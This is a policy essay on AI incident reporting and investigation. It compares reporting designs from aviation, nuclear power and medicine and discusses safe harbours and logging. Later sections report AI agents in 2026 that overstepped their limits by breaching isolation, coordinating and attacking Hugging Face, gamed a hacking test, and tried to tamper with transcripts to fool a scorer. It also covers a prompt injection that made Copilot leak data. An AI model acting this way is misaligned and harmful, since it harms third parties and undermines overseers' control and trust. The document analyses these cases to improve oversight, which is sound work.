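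Companies often know the most about their own failures but have reasons not to share them. McGregor points out that a detailed internal account of a harm is what a claimant's lawyer would want to find. He had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own incident data, but concedes that after eight years this has not happened as he wanted. For example, several of the 2026 agent break-ins were recorded only in companies' logs for weeks or months, so a database compiled from news reports could not have included them during that time.

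Some victims never learn that AI was involved. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. An applicant learns only that the bank has refused the loan. Nobody can see the pattern without comparing many decisions, and the bank may replace the model before anyone makes that comparison.

### What automated monitoring misses

Developers can search their logs for harm that journalists never hear about, but automated monitoring also has large gaps. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The monitors for generative AI also raised more false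 alarms, 11.0% against 3.8%.

These were service failures. About half involved poor performance, such as slow responses, and over a third were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output from the model. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about fraud, discrimination or self-harm. The "people" include Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers. Part of the gap may close with time, because nearly half the AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other services.

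But Chen and colleagues also found that users were often the ones to report invalid output. This makes sense because a monitor can easily measure a delay but has more trouble judging whether an answer is wrong. Social harms are probably even harder to detect automatically. Users may also be less likely to report them than a business customer is to report a software failure, because someone who is slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot may be satisfied with it.

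### Harms with no single event

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls a harm like gradual dependence a "standing condition", meaning a continuing, low-level harm across a large population, with no clear start or end. It gives the example of Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found a severe potential to disempower the user in fewer than one in 1,000, but also found that the proportion grew between late 2024 and late 2025.

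Gomez and colleagues devised eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and tested them on ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events. Psychological harm from chatbots met them only when the researchers grouped many minor cases together. But a harm that is always present in many countries would then always meet the criteria, so authorities would either be on permanent alert, which would soon become meaningless, or ignore the harm.

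One proposed solution comes from financial supervision. Banks expect some fraud, so they compare losses with a normal level and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. For AI, regulators and developers would first agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously, and then set the levels or increases that a developer must report.

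Suppose, to invent an example, that 0.15% of a chatbot's 800 million weekly users show signs of planning suicide, and that the tolerance is 0.18%. If a new version of the model raised the share to 0.2%, the developer would have to report it, even though no single conversation had counted as an incident. But if the share stayed at 0.15% while the number of users doubled, the number of people affected would rise from 1.2 million to 2.4 million without triggering a report. A tolerance therefore needs to limit the number of people as well as the rate. Another risk is that people will come to accept whatever level of harm exists when monitoring begins.

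The first step is to agree on categories, which is difficult. Gomez and colleagues write that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. Mengesha and colleagues, citing the same OpenAI publication, put the share with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent alone at 0.15%. The broader group can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the 0.07% probably covers only psychosis and mania. Comparing several companies without common definitions seems hopeless if careful researchers can mix up two categories from a single company.

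### Who would measure it?

Only developers have the chatbot conversations, and Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have the least incentive to report what they find. A bank knows its fraud losses because money has left an account and a customer has complained. A chatbot company would have to estimate harm with a classifier that it had probably designed itself, and a small change to the classifier could move the estimate above or below the tolerated level. Mengesha and colleagues note OpenAI's warning that small differences in how rare events are measured can greatly affect the numbers.

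The conversations also don't show what caused the distress. People who are already unwell may turn to a chatbot for help, so a rise in worrying conversations could mean the product is doing damage or that more people trust it. The rate of bad responses is a better measure of the developer's conduct, but it would not measure dependence. To detect dependence, researchers would need to follow the same people for months and compare them with similar people who used chatbots less.

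Surveys could supply some of this without access to company logs. Mengesha and colleagues cite a spring 2025 survey which found that 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions and 12% used them for emotional support. These figures measure exposure rather than harm, but a health agency could add questions about sleep, friendships and mood. The most credible arrangement would probably combine such surveys with regular figures from developers, based on a regulator's definitions, and have outsiders check a sample of the conversations. Those checks would intrude on users' privacy, since the reviewers would read some of the most intimate things people write.

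### What the records are good for

Despite these gaps, the records have had some influence. McGregor reports that *The Guardian* used the AI Incident Database's analysis in an article on deepfake fraud, and that the OECD's common framework for reporting incidents built partly on the database's work. Sidhu and colleagues list studies that used public records to find recurring types of harm, compare developers' assumptions about risk with what happened, and examine who took responsibility afterwards.

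These uses depend mostly on the content of the cases rather than their number. One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm can happen. A set of verified cases without duplicates also gives a minimum for the total harm.

The records can't support ranking companies or countries by safety or setting insurance premiums, and a low number of reports doesn't show that a harm is rare. McGregor advises governments to start by collecting AI security incidents, because governments already have procedures for security data and companies are less likely to resist. This is politically sensible and would have suited the agent break-ins, but it would do little for harms like chatbot dependence, where the public records are weakest.

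## How should a reporting system for AI incidents be designed?

A reporting system for AI incidents has to get information from companies that have reasons to withhold it, and get it while it is still useful. Other industries have worked on this problem for half a century, with mixed results.

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared incident reporting in nine industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They break the design of a reporting system into seven choices: what it is for, who files and receives the reports, which types of incident it covers, how close an event must come to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's name, and what happens after a report is filed. Nearly every choice involves a trade-off. They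 did not weigh overall costs against benefits, and their cases are all American, so the study is better evidence of what is feasible than of what works best.

### Learning or accountability

A reporting system can help an industry learn from its failures or help the authorities hold somebody responsible for them. Few systems do both, because the two aims call for opposite designs. If an aviation regulator can fine a pilot for what she reports, she has a reason not to report it. But if the regulator promises never to use reports to punish anyone, it loses some of its power to deter carelessness.

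Requiring companies to report incidents to officials with enforcement power can reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study of US laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The laws reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care once they knew that officials would hear of a breach. A system built only for learning would not have this benefit.

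Aviation has separate systems for the two purposes. Airlines must report certain accidents, while pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report mistakes through voluntary programmes, of which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has at least eight. Having so many programmes adds complexity, since somebody has to run them and people have to know which one to use.

### Who reports, and to whom

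Taking reports from more kinds of people gives more complete information but also more duplicates. One study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and airliners reached the FAA's records. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

Harm from AI probably spreads like harm from pesticides. Pesticides affect both farm workers and shoppers, while doctors, poison centres, laboratories and state agencies each see part of the damage. An AI model passes from its developer to a company that builds an app on it, and then to the app's users. In a European survey, 81% of consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. A duty to report incidents that applied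 only to model developers would therefore miss many complaints unless the companies deploying the models had to pass them on.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar argument about New York's RAISE Act, which covers only developers of very large models. The paper points out that a developer that releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot see what goes wrong afterwards. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that copies itself from one device to the next) that adapted its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released such a worm, the company that trained the model would have no logs to search.

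Matias and Zhang want reporting to span the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. They would also judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate, instead of by the computing power used in training. These criteria are closer to what makes an agent dangerous, but lawyers could dispute how autonomous a booking agent is, and computing operations are easier to measure. Thousands of small firms might also have to report. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would keep the computing-power test and require incident reports from any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

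Victims can report too, although they may not know whom to name. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it (agent attribution). This would help with careless companies much more than with criminals, who would presumably remove any identifying mark.

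Who receives the reports also affects whether people file them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, therefore took over the reports in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since.

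NASA's reporting system gives up the power to order airlines to fix problems in exchange for their trust. California's system for AI seems to offer less of both. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The state also doesn't promise companies that officials won't act on their reports.

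### Which incidents, and how close to harm

Wei and Heim distinguish three kinds of incident: safety incidents, in which an AI system harms people; security incidents, in which people attack the AI system; and rights violations, such as discrimination. The distinction affects how widely an agency should share a report, because publishing the details of a security flaw may help the next attacker, while publishing a safety hazard mostly helps people avoid it. Most of the reporting systems they studied do not take reports of both safety incidents and rights violations.

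The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were safety failures for the companies that ran the agents and security breaches for the organisations whose systems they entered. Separate reporting systems for safety and security would each receive only part of the information about such an incident. A single system can route each report to the right office, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does with chemical spills and rail accidents, but it needs staff to do the routing. American cybersecurity has no such system, and 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other.

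A law that covers only actual harm may miss most incidents, judging by healthcare. In one hospital study, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. But near misses are harder to define than injuries, and many are trivial. They also predict accidents only if the two have the same causes, which nobody has established for AI.

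A vague definition of what must be reported makes evasion easier. When American rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects car makers had to hand over, some makers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the problem that investigators had identified. A precise definition can also leave a loophole. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

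Designers of a reporting system also have to choose which stages of a product's life it covers. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes a legal duty to report AI incidents that threaten national security, but only those that happen after a company has deployed the AI system. Most of the agent break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, so such a regime might have missed them.

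### Compulsory or voluntary

Compulsory reporting usually covers a short list of severe events, because a legislature can hardly punish people for failing to report every concern. Voluntary reporting can cover a wider range, but it depends on people making the effort to report.

Drug safety shows how often harm goes unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reactions doctors had reported with the number found by other means. The median under-reporting rate was 94%. At that rate, about 16 reactions go unreported for every one in the official records. In studies of specific serious reactions that particular drugs were known to cause, the median was still 85%.

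Making reports compulsory helps, but some people still don't file them. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where American law requires health workers to report reactions to vaccines. They conclude that reporting works best for risks that the reporter also wants to reduce, or where the law adds an incentive such as a safe harbour. A developer wants to hear about bugs that annoy its customers, for example, but may be much less keen to learn that its most engaged users are becoming dependent on its chatbot.

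An AI company also has stronger commercial reasons than a family doctor not to report incidents. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and their products keep detailed logs. An inspector with access to those logs could check a sample and estimate how much each company had left out. Under-reporting should therefore be easier to measure among frontier developers than among doctors, because there are a million doctors and an inspector would have to rely on their memories.

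### Names and limited immunity

NASA's system is confidential but not anonymous. A pilot writes her name and phone number on a strip at the top of the form so that an analyst can call her with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details from the report and returns the strip, stamped with the date. If the FAA later discovers the mistake by other means, the pilot can show the strip. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will waive the penalty if she reported within ten days, did not act deliberately, and has not been found in violation during the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

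The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gives up some accountability by protecting people who report, but gets a lot of information in return. It has received more than two million reports, including information that was available nowhere else. Each report has a strip with the reporter's contact details, which ASRS removes once it has finished any follow-up. Analysts need those details because the first account of a failure often omits whatever the reporter did not think relevant, and in a fully anonymous system they could not call the reporter to ask.

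Copying the design of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has not always worked. The Federal Railroad Administration created a similar system for rail, which NASA also runs, but only 23 of about 800 American railways joined. Some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute the success of ASRS partly to the FAA's early efforts to involve the people who would use it.

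There are further reasons to doubt that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would suit AI. A pilot values immunity because the FAA can take away her licence, whereas an AI developer generally has no licence to lose. Removing names also protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands much better than one company among five or six. A report about an unreleased model with unusual hacking skills would identify its developer to anyone in the industry. Finally, ASRS protects individuals, while most AI proposals would protect companies, which have lawyers and can work out whether being candid benefits them. An AI engineer who notices a close call may fear her employer more than the government.

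### What happens to a report

An incident report helps prevent harm only if someone acts on it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Because of a misleading gauge, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. Engineers at the company that had designed the reactor warned their managers that operators at other plants needed clearer instructions, but the company had not sent any by March 1979, when the same sequence began at Three Mile Island and the core partly melted.

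The industry had therefore noticed and understood its near miss, but had not told the people who needed to know. Later that year the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which in 1980 began screening reports of events at every plant. Its staff pick out the significant events, work out their causes and send advice to all operators. Inspectors, many of them on loan from other plants, later visit to check whether operators have followed the recommendations.

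INPO keeps most of this confidential. A consumer group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the government for copies of INPO's reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that officials could withhold them because the industry had supplied them voluntarily. This confidentiality lets nuclear plants share information more candidly with each other, but it denies the public some of the best evidence about their safety.

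The closest equivalent in AI is an agreement between Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), it covers flaws that could compromise safety or security, unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent that misbehaves on its own does not clearly fit any of these categories, and details of how the companies use the agreement are unclear.

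A membership body like INPO might suit AI because the industry has so few developers, but AI companies compete for the same customers. Most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies and had little to lose by helping each other. Each nuclear operator also knew that another meltdown anywhere could close its own plant, and a regulator with power over its licence backed INPO's advice. To supply some of the pressure that AI companies lack, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the companies, that would review its members' incidents. Members would have their own money at stake, which would give them a reason to care about each other's mistakes.

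AI products also change much faster than reactors. A lesson about a valve may stay useful for 40 years, but a developer may retire a model before anyone finishes investigating it. Reports that describe how training or testing went wrong should stay useful longer than reports about a particular model's quirks.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one thing. A single reporting form is unlikely to serve all three well, because a company whose agent has escaped might need to warn its competitors within hours, give officials an account within days and help the victim throughout.

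### Where the AI proposals conflict

There is broad agreement among researchers that AI needs better incident reporting, but their proposals differ considerably.

| Proposal | Who would report | What they would report | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase (CSET) | organisations by law, others voluntarily | incidents listed in regulations, in a standard format | one set of minimum rules for all agencies |
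| Bommasani and colleagues (California Report) | developers by law, users voluntarily | a tightly defined set of harms at first | regular reviews that can widen the criteria |
| GovAI | frontier developers | near misses as well as harm, including during training and testing | trial safe harbours and checks on repairs |
| Matias and Zhang | companies throughout the deployment chain | incidents involving open models and agents too | cheaper reporting and rules on conflicts of interest |

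*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and "citizen reporting" by the public, journalists and watchdogs. Dixon and Frase combine the three because any single channel has failings. For example, voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. All three channels would use a common format, and an independent agency would investigate the significant cases.

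A common format makes incidents easier to count, but someone has to choose the categories in advance, which is a drawback when the aim is to notice harms that nobody anticipated. A form with a few fixed fields and plenty of room for a narrative would avoid most of this problem, though staff would have more to read.

Proposals disagree most about whether to include near misses. The California Report (Bommasani et al., 2025) advises starting with narrow criteria, because broad ones in other fields have buried useful reports under useless ones. Officials would then review the reports and widen the criteria where necessary. GovAI wants near misses included now, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. If the criteria are so narrow that hardly any reports arrive, as may be happening under SB 53, officials will have almost nothing to help them decide whether to widen them.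 This problem could not have been seen when the California Report was published in June 2025.

GovAI seems right about frontier developers, who are few, well funded and able to search their own logs. For the thousands of companies that build on their models, starting narrowly makes more sense.

The California Report also suggests that developers who test a model thoroughly before release and publish a summary of the results could be exempt from some mandatory reporting. That would reward good behaviour, but in 2026 agents broke out during the tests themselves. Developers would therefore still need to report incidents that happen during testing.

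GovAI would also specify which data developers must preserve, require them to plan how to fix each failure, and have someone check that they fixed it. Matias and Zhang give another reason to preserve data. They argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this. If so, investigators will need the logs, because they shouldn't rely on the model's explanation of what it did.

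### Should a candid report be protected?

A safe harbour is a legal promise not to use a candid report, or not to use it fully, against the person who makes it. It is probably the hardest design choice, because facts that help prevent further injuries also help victims win in court.

If a company discovers that an update has made its chatbot more likely to encourage self-harm, a full report would give the date staff noticed the problem, what they thought caused it and how long they took to withdraw the update. Other developers could then check their own models within days. But a bereaved family's lawyer could use the same report to show that the company knew about the danger while their child was still using the product.

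Developers can cite good evidence that fear of liability suppresses reports. Individuals and companies in other fields commonly name it as a top reason for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the law protected those reports from disclosure in court, though their actual behavior might change less. Wei and Heim add that firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which would leave little to include in even a compulsory report. McGregor notes that many companies already collect user complaints, bug reports and model flaws without calling them "incidents" or "harm".

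Victims' advocates can reply that manufacturers have used protective orders and secret settlements to keep product defects from the public, sometimes while other people kept using the product. A safe harbour could add to this secrecy. It could also reward a company for confessing just before a journalist published the story. And it is unfair to ask an injured person to give up compensation so that strangers will be safer.

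Safety researchers disagree about whether companies that report incidents need protection from liability. GovAI recommends trying safe harbours on a small scale. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy think tank IAPS, also proposes protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues instead that thorough documentation already reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers, citing nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. That may well be true for a company that has taken every reasonable precaution, but it offers little reassurance to a careless one, whose report regulators need more.

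#### When does reporting pay?

Suppose a company would have to pay L if an incident became known, the chance of it becoming known without a report is p, and the fine for concealing it is F. If the company cares only about money, it will report the incident when L is less than p × (L + F), its expected payment if it conceals the incident.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would lose $50 million if an incident became known, and that an unreported incident has a one in five chance of being discovered. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, staying silent has an expected cost of $10.2 million and reporting costs $50 million, so the company stays silent. Reporting would be less expensive only if the fine exceeded $200 million, which the EU's penalties could do for a very large company.

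A safe harbour instead lowers the cost of reporting. If the law capped what the company paid after a prompt report at $10 million, reporting would be slightly cheaper than silence. Victims as a group might lose very little, because without the cap they would have a one-in-five chance of collecting $50 million, an average of $10 million. Victims whose cases would have come to light anyway would receive less, but those who would otherwise never have found out would receive some compensation.

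On this reasoning, a safe harbour should cover hidden incidents and exclude obvious ones, such as a death that the family already attributes to the product. ASRS follows roughly this principle when it denies immunity for accidents. The calculation assumes that victims hear about the report, so the company would have to notify them to qualify for protection. The calculation also leaves out harm to the company's reputation, which may matter more to a large AI company than the damages.

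#### Compromises used elsewhere

Several American laws protect part of a report and leave the rest open to lawyers:

- **Healthcare:** under a 2005 law, analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations are privileged, but the patient's medical records are not.
- **Cybersecurity:** a 2022 law on critical infrastructure keeps incident reports, and drafts made solely to prepare them, out of court. A plaintiff can still obtain the underlying logs and emails.
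- **Medicines:** a company's report of a side effect does not count as an admission that the drug caused it.

The distinction between facts and analysis is attractive, but it would be harder to maintain for AI incidents. Any doctor can make reasonable sense of a medical record, whereas the record of an AI incident may consist of millions of lines from thousands of test runs, and the company's own analysis may be the only intelligible account of them. A family that won the right to see the logs but not the analysis couldn't afford to make use of them. Courts could let an independent expert examine the logs at the company's expense.

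IAPS suggests another approach, in which developers pay a deposit at the start and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. This rewards candour without limiting anyone's right to sue. But someone has to judge good faith, and a company could take part diligently for years while leaving out its most important incident.

The US government has both made threats and called for leniency. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A month later, the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer, according to an unnamed official cited in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report. Task force officials reportedly argued that the standards for taking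 action over cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing important information.

If the account is accurate, this is a much weaker promise than the one pilots get. The task force was only advising the agencies, and even if they held back, a state attorney general or a private plaintiff could still sue. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to wait and see. A time limit still makes sense for an experiment if somebody counts the reports before and after.

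The case for protecting those who report is strongest for near misses, because nobody has been hurt and no victim loses compensation. Wei and Heim find a consensus that voluntary reports of near misses should go unpunished. For actual harm, the evidence supports narrower protection, such as reduced fines for prompt reports and legal privilege for the analysis, with the victim's right to damages intact. Even that is partly a guess, because most of the research concerns pilots and doctors deciding whether to admit their own mistakes, and companies may behave quite differently.

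### Would agencies drown in reports?

A reporting system can still work when it receives many reports, although critics of broad reporting duties worry that officials will get more than they can read. ASRS had received two million reports by 2023, an average of about 42,000 a year. At least two experienced analysts read each report. They look first for hazards that need an immediate warning, then combine reports of the same event.

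Drug regulators receive far too many reports to investigate each one, so they look for unusual patterns. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) described a widely used measure, the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of reports about one drug that mention a given reaction with the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports about the drug that mention the reaction, b is the number that do not, and c and d are the same counts for the other drugs. Evans and colleagues looked more closely when the ratio was at least 2, there were at least three cases, and a chi-squared test gave a value of at least 4, which suggested that chance was an unlikely explanation.

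The method could be applied to chatbots. Suppose an agency has 2,000 reports about one chatbot, 60 of which mention encouragement of self-harm, and 18,000 reports about all the others, 180 of which do. The shares are 3% and 1%, so the ratio is 3. The agency can calculate this without knowing how many people use each product. Under-reporting matters less, as long as people are equally likely to report each kind of problem for every product. A newspaper story about one chatbot and suicide would break that assumption by prompting more self-harm reports about that chatbot, so a high ratio justifies an investigation but doesn't prove the chatbot is at fault.

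Ratios are useless for a rare event such as an agent escaping from a test, where a single report may be the most important of the year. A person should read these reports on the day they arrive, which seems manageable because only a few companies send them. A sensible agency would keep two queues, one for frontier developers that staff read in full and one for the public that software sorts first. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center already offers a portal where developers and the public can report confidentially. But Cal OES doesn't have to review the public's reports, so some may go unread, including those from victims whom no developer has noticed.

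Other industries also filter reports at lower levels first. Local and state bodies handle most pesticide cases and pass the significant ones up, and the International Atomic Energy Agency receives reports that national systems have already sorted. It also helps to let companies file a short first report and complete it later, as the EU already does.

Cost is a fair concern, but a modest one. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, estimated in 2024 that its planned reporting rules would bring in about 210,000 reports over 11 years and cost the government about $1.2 billion. That is roughly $5,700 per report, including the cost of building the system. At that rate, an AI office that received 1,400 reports a year would need about $8 million annually. Reports about AI agents probably take longer to analyse, but even several times that sum would be small compared with what frontier AI companies spend.

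Qualified staff may be harder to find than money, and a reporting office needs them because understanding a few reports is more useful than filing thousands. LawAI argues that California's emergency office and attorney general both need specialised expertise to evaluate incidents, and people with that expertise can earn far more at the companies they would be examining. Shaffer Shane, writing for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposes that the UK government build its capacity gradually. It could start with a pilot database for the gap that those involved consider most urgent, and later extend it to reports from all British regulators.

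## Who should investigate a serious AI incident?

An incident report gives an early account of what happened, usually from the company involved. An investigation should add evidence secured before it disappears, a timeline that outsiders have checked, an explanation of the causes, and recommendations that a named organisation has to answer. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI investigated itself and let three outsiders examine part of the evidence for six days.

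### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation safety specialists use to explain human error. It sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include training, the agent's standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include an unclear task, a web page containing malicious text and problems with tools. A cognitive error can occur when the agent notices information, interprets it, chooses a course of action or carries it out. The term describes observable behaviour and doesn't imply that a model thinks as a person does.

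The three kinds of cause usually form a chain, with the cognitive error closest to the harm. In one case, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, called EchoLeak, that let an email with hidden instructions make Copilot reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had failed and that the attacker's text had reached the model. They couldn't tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway, and those two errors probably need different repairs.

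To tell them apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, including the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked, and a record of recent changes to the system. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep details of what the agent did with each tool and whose credentials it used. Much of this is private, so they propose putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the rest for investigators who ask.

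AI companies have to keep records long enough for investigators to request them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Some customers of OpenAI and Anthropic could arrange for the company to store nothing. In at least four of the 2026 agent cases, the developer took more than 50 days to notice what had happened. The evidence survived because the agents were working for the companies themselves or in tests of their models. If a customer's agent had done the same things, the company might have deleted the logs under a 30-day policy before anyone knew to look. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent can spend money or use someone's accounts, which seems a sensible minimum.

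### Three outsiders at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident so far. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

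The investigators had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice because their early drafts rested on incomplete data. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board where the agents communicated. They also had 1.2 million entries from the board itself, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To check for gaps, they took 100 random messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They revised the report substantially after each return visit, so it would have been much weaker had they stayed only the two days they planned.

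The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way. Many agents had found a way to get the right answer by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had got its answer, so these agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

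The agents were also surprisingly well organised. One with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed the work on. Some agents ruined their own chances on the test to run experiments that might help the rest. More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part, even though many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task.

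At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small trials of a way to do it. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, but Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, a news report on the findings, said the agents had hidden their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers. Cheating a test and deceiving overseers call for different levels of alarm, and only someone who had read the transcripts could have told which the agents were trying to do.

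#### What they could not examine

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered the models and their instructions, actions and reasoning. They did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive the security damage was, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. They also left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it had arisen in training. The scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards, which had been going on since May, and their compromise of part of OpenAI's own network after the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that commentators asked why OpenAI had set such narrow limits and allowed only six days.

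The investigators could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators could ask for data but not fetch it themselves. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, except a general description of the terms. In return, they could say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation, and they said it had not. One deletion they marked in the text concerned how the main model had been trained and used.

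Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the three investigators couldn't read them all. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although about 5% of the attackers were instances of the same model. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out. The account of what the agents wanted is less certain than the broad findings, which are probably reliable because the investigators checked important passages by hand and the message counts don't depend on interpretation.

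### The companies' own accounts

OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as the outside investigation, covers much of what the investigators could not. In July, Arnold and Llerena, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, had listed questions that any inquiry should answer, including whether the company had seen similar incidents beforehand. OpenAI disclosed that it had. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A second alert on 5 July led to repairs, but the leaders responsible did not understand how significant the agents' communication was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

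OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not used it in these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

These admissions are damaging, and OpenAI deserves credit for making them. But the public has only the company's word for how the warnings were missed. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, but it chose the advisers itself.

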